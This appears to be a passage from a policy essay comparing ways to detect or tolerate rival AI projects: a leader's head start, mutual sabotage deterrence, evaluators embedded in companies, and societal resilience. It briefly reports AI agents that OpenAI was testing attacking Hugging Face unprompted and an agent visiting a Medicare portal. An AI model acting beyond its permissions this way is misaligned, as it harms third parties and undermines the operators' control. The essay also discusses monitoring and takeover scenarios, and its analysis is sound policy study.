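| Tracking researchers' jobs | May reveal recruitment to a secret project | Reveals who has left, moved or lost favour |
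| Software on researchers' work devices | Detects forbidden work | Can reveal contacts with journalists or critics |
| Screening requests to AI models | Detects banned research by AI | Can reveal what millions of users ask about |
| Rewards for informants | Expose hidden groups | Encourage people to denounce one another |

Whistleblowing is safe only if the authority receiving the reports is trustworthy. Bostrom suggests that if nuclear weapons were easy to make, harsh policing might follow, including informant networks with big rewards and frequent police raids on people's homes.

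Automated screening would reduce what human officials read, and a system that returned only verdicts would reduce it further. But whoever chose the rules could make the same software flag criticism of the government instead of new training algorithms, and users would see no difference. Rival governments could guard against this by jointly approving every change to the rules, but that would not help if both wanted the change.

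The measures in the table that are least useful for repression are those aimed at factories and data centres. If dangerous projects came to need only a few chips, these measures would be much less able to find rivals, and an enforcer would have to rely more on watching people.

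## Would an arrangement that sees less be enough?

An arrangement that could work despite missing some projects wouldn't have to watch so many people. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed or begun four such arrangements. Each depends on a different reason for thinking that a missed project would do limited harm.

### A leader far ahead of its rivals

A dominant state that only wants to keep its lead can ignore any project too far behind to catch up before somebody notices it. Suppose a rival is d months of progress behind the leader and advances v times as fast. It closes v − 1 months of the gap every month, so it catches up after d/(v − 1) months. If v is 1.5, a rival six months behind needs a year to catch up, and a rival two years behind needs four years. Checking on the second rival once a year would give plenty of warning. A rival slower than the leader never catches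 up. The leader could therefore watch a few foreign laboratories closely and leave almost all small projects alone.

Current leads are too short for the leader to relax much. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, to protect that lead, he backs restrictions on the supply of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, stronger safeguards against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one.

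Theft and distillation are also the main reason to doubt that a lead can replace detection. A rival that copies a leading model closes most of the gap at once, and a leader watching only the rival's own research would get no warning. One reply is that copying only brings a rival level with the copied model, and its own research may be much slower, as it is for the follower in Gan's model. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise thinks that America's lead over China is larger than Amodei allows, especially in the ability to push the frontier.

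That reply helps only a leader whose sole worry is being overtaken. A model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen is still dangerous when the leader has a better one. The warning times also shrink if a rival is the first to automate its research. At ten times the leader's pace, a rival two years behind would catch up in under three months.

A leader also loses some of its lead whenever it slows down to make its systems safer. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. If every American company did the same and Chinese companies did not, a six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead.

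### Threats of sabotage between states

A longer lead gives other states more to fear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start. Hendrycks et al. call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say it already describes relations between the superpowers, and that governments should recognise and maintain it.

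Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses. A state would begin by spying on a rival's developers. It could then covertly sabotage the project, for instance by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, missile strikes on them, and finally wider hostilities. Building underground would not offer much protection. They estimate that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could get at it during construction.

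For this to work, each state has to see the other's largest projects and judge what they are for, but it does not have to find a dozen people with a few chips. Imperfect detection is far more tolerable when there are so few projects to find. If the world had three such projects and a state had a 90 per cent chance of finding each in time, it would have a 73 per cent chance of finding all three. With a hundred projects, it would almost certainly miss at least one.

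Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most companies would be easy, since a flaw in the messaging program Slack or in iPhones that the maker had not discovered would be enough. They would also use inspections, which a state could demand under threat of sabotage, to avoid attacks on data centres that only run chatbots. Their model for these is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. Terrorists are harder to deter, so the strategy also includes keeping track of AI chips to stop terrorists from getting them. It therefore needs more visibility than deterrence alone would.

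MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds the biggest problem with the red line, the act that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as one example, and he expects this stage to last months and to be noticeable. MIRI objects that it may go too fast, and that waiting for it leaves almost no margin for error. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that pace, if an intelligence agency took three months to notice the project and confirm what it was, the project would already have made two and a half years of progress.

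An earlier red line is hard to see for other reasons. AI takes over research gradually, so a government could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too, so a spy can't rely on finding a project with a suspicious purpose. Developers often can't predict what their own next model will be able to do, and a foreign agency knows less than they do. Inspections would help, but the state needs the threat of sabotage to get inspectors in, and that threat is believable only if the state can already see something without them.

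Even a state that saw everything might only slow its rival. MIRI points out that developers can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have hit. In tabletop exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. The sample is small, and players in an exercise risk nothing, but a delay seems unlikely to deter a government that believes it is competing for permanent supremacy. The deterring state would then have to threaten something worse than sabotage, with a higher risk of war.

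*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, repeats the original claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a lasting advantage. This prediction is plausible, but it doesn't make the rival's project any easier to see. The MIRI essay also raises the question of why, apart from export controls, governments weren't already making such threats in 2025. They may not have thought superintelligence was close, or they may have been acting in secret.

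MIRI's essay proposes moving the red line to things that outsiders can observe, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. States would threaten each other over building the means for advanced AI, long before anyone knew what a model could do. This would solve much of the visibility problem, since satellites can see a site with 10,000 chips, but it would also delay some of AI's benefits. The result would be close to MIRI's halt, enforced by threats. The permitted number of chips would still have to keep falling, eventually below what satellites can detect.

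### Evaluators inside the largest companies

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can read things that a spy would have to guess. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

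Amodei argued for acting now because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. He was also alarmed by a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. His plan would slow development without stopping it. After the evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

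On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, engage an independent outside evaluator, and have a board committee oversee this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply and still learn very different amounts about their own models.

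The first test of how much an evaluator would see was at Anthropic, which announced on 15 October that METR had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish findings without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions, such as customer data and some details of how the models work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

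Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its paperwork. He adds that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. But evaluators don't have to read everything if the company can't predict what they will read. If 1 per cent of internal records showed a violation, reading 300 chosen at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. This works only if the violation is written down and the evaluators can open the file. thezvi argues that the need to protect trade secrets has so far kept companies from giving all the access they promised. A company's incident reports also leave out anything the company itself missed, such as the OpenAI agent's visit to the Medicare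 portal.

Written risk reports are easier to manipulate. thezvi doubts that any required report could prevent a company from complying while hiding what mattered, and says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps another for its own use. The practical answer is to give somebody the power to act on bad results. Amodei (2026) went further in November and asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would cover only the leading companies, require embedded evaluators, and let regulators block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. It would restrict models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing, but proposes no values for the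 levels.

The plan would also require a company that trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. Ninety days is half of a six-month lead, but the company would lose less than that because its researchers could keep using the previous model.

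An evaluator at Anthropic learns nothing about a secret laboratory elsewhere, which is a much larger gap than anything the six people might overlook in the building. The arrangement allows every project outside the companies it covers, on the assumption that these projects are too far behind to matter. It therefore depends on how far ahead the leader is, which is why Amodei combines it with export controls. He also calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

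Coordination with China has hardly begun. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. A hotline can calm a crisis, but it can't expose a hidden project because it carries only what a government chooses to report. Both sides were hostile to Amodei's plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. If the two governments wanted to check each other's large developers, Harack and colleagues think the data-centre part could be possible within a few years of serious effort.

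### Defences instead of detection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would mostly do without a search for rival projects. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations adopted them slowly. They expect the same of AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also reject the idea that a more intelligent system will inevitably gain power over people. They argue that companies and governments decide what an AI system may do, and can limit its permissions, monitor it and shut it off.

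On this view, trying to keep AI in a few hands is hopeless and harmful. The knowledge needed to train a capable model is already widespread, criminals ignore licences, and falling training costs make it less practical to watch data centres. Keeping the restrictions effective would require ever harsher measures. The falling number of chips in MIRI's own estimates supports this part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if everybody depends on a few AI systems, a flaw in one can do damage everywhere at once.

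They recommend resilience instead, meaning that society should get better at limiting damage and recovering from it. Many defences work regardless of which model an attacker used. A persuasive email may be meant for advertising or fraud, and the AI system writing it has no way to distinguish the two, but email filters and web browsers can block fraudulent messages and sites whoever wrote them. Software companies can use AI to find flaws before criminals do. Governments can require reports of accidents, protect whistleblowers and pay for early warning systems. The authorities would watch for attacks, accidents and outbreaks of disease, which are usually much easier to notice than a training run.

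The hardest objection to this position, from Hendrycks and colleagues, is that defence doesn't always win. They believe attackers have a strong advantage in biological terrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A new disease can spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine. Bostrom's "easy nukes" would be worse still, since no defence would protect a city from them.

Part of the reply is that an attacker needs more than a model. Someone with the design for a germ still has to make it, and companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, a precaution Hendrycks and colleagues also support. Defenders can often fix many problems once they look for them. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems in 2026. That is also a reason to worry about other organisations, few of which have as much money or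 as much reason to be careful.

Events in 2026 bear on the forecast of slow change, but less directly than they seem to. When Amodei says that AI progress has accelerated, he is talking about progress inside AI companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about how fast the rest of society adopts the results. Hospitals and factories could take decades to adopt AI even if laboratories advance quickly. But slow adoption does little to reduce the need for detection, because a dangerous project doesn't need the rest of society to adopt anything. The Hugging Face attack also casts some doubt on the claim that operators can keep AI systems within set limits. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds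 of billions of dollars in damage.

Damage on that scale would be terrible, but a society could recover from it and improve its defences. If a single superintelligence killed everyone, recovery would be impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that scenario as too speculative to build policy on, and doubt that anyone can give it a meaningful probability. MIRI regards it as the expected outcome. This disagreement largely determines how many missed projects a person thinks the world could survive, and better evidence about chip smuggling or satellite images would not settle it.

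### What each arrangement has to see

Governments could combine several of these arrangements. Better defences would reduce the harm from missed projects under any of them, and the United States could have evaluators inside American companies and still spy on Chinese ones. But some arrangements conflict. A state can't easily invite a rival's inspectors into its laboratories while preparing to sabotage the rival's, and a leader that slows down for safety has less time to notice a follower.

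The table compares the four arrangements with an enforced halt or monopoly. MIRI's proposed change to mutual deterrence has its own row because it changes what states have to watch.

| Arrangement | What is watched | Tolerated misses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced halt or monopoly | Chips, data centres and researchers everywhere | Almost none, if one success is enough | Small projects are the hardest to find |
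| Leader far ahead | The few rivals close to the frontier | Any project too far behind to catch up unnoticed | The lead is short, and rivals can copy the leader's models |
| Mutual deterrence | Large state projects and their purpose | Small projects; large ones for a while, if found before they finish | The red line is hard to see, and sabotage may only cause delay |
| Mutual deterrence with MIRI's earlier red line | Chip factories and large concentrations of chips | Projects with too few chips to show up from outside | The limit must keep falling as training gets cheaper |
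| Rules for the largest developers | The inside of a handful of companies | Every project outside those companies | Secret and foreign projects are untouched, and current commitments are voluntary |
| Resilience | Attacks, accidents and outbreaks | Nearly all projects, as long as society can recover from the harm | Some attacks may have no adequate defence |
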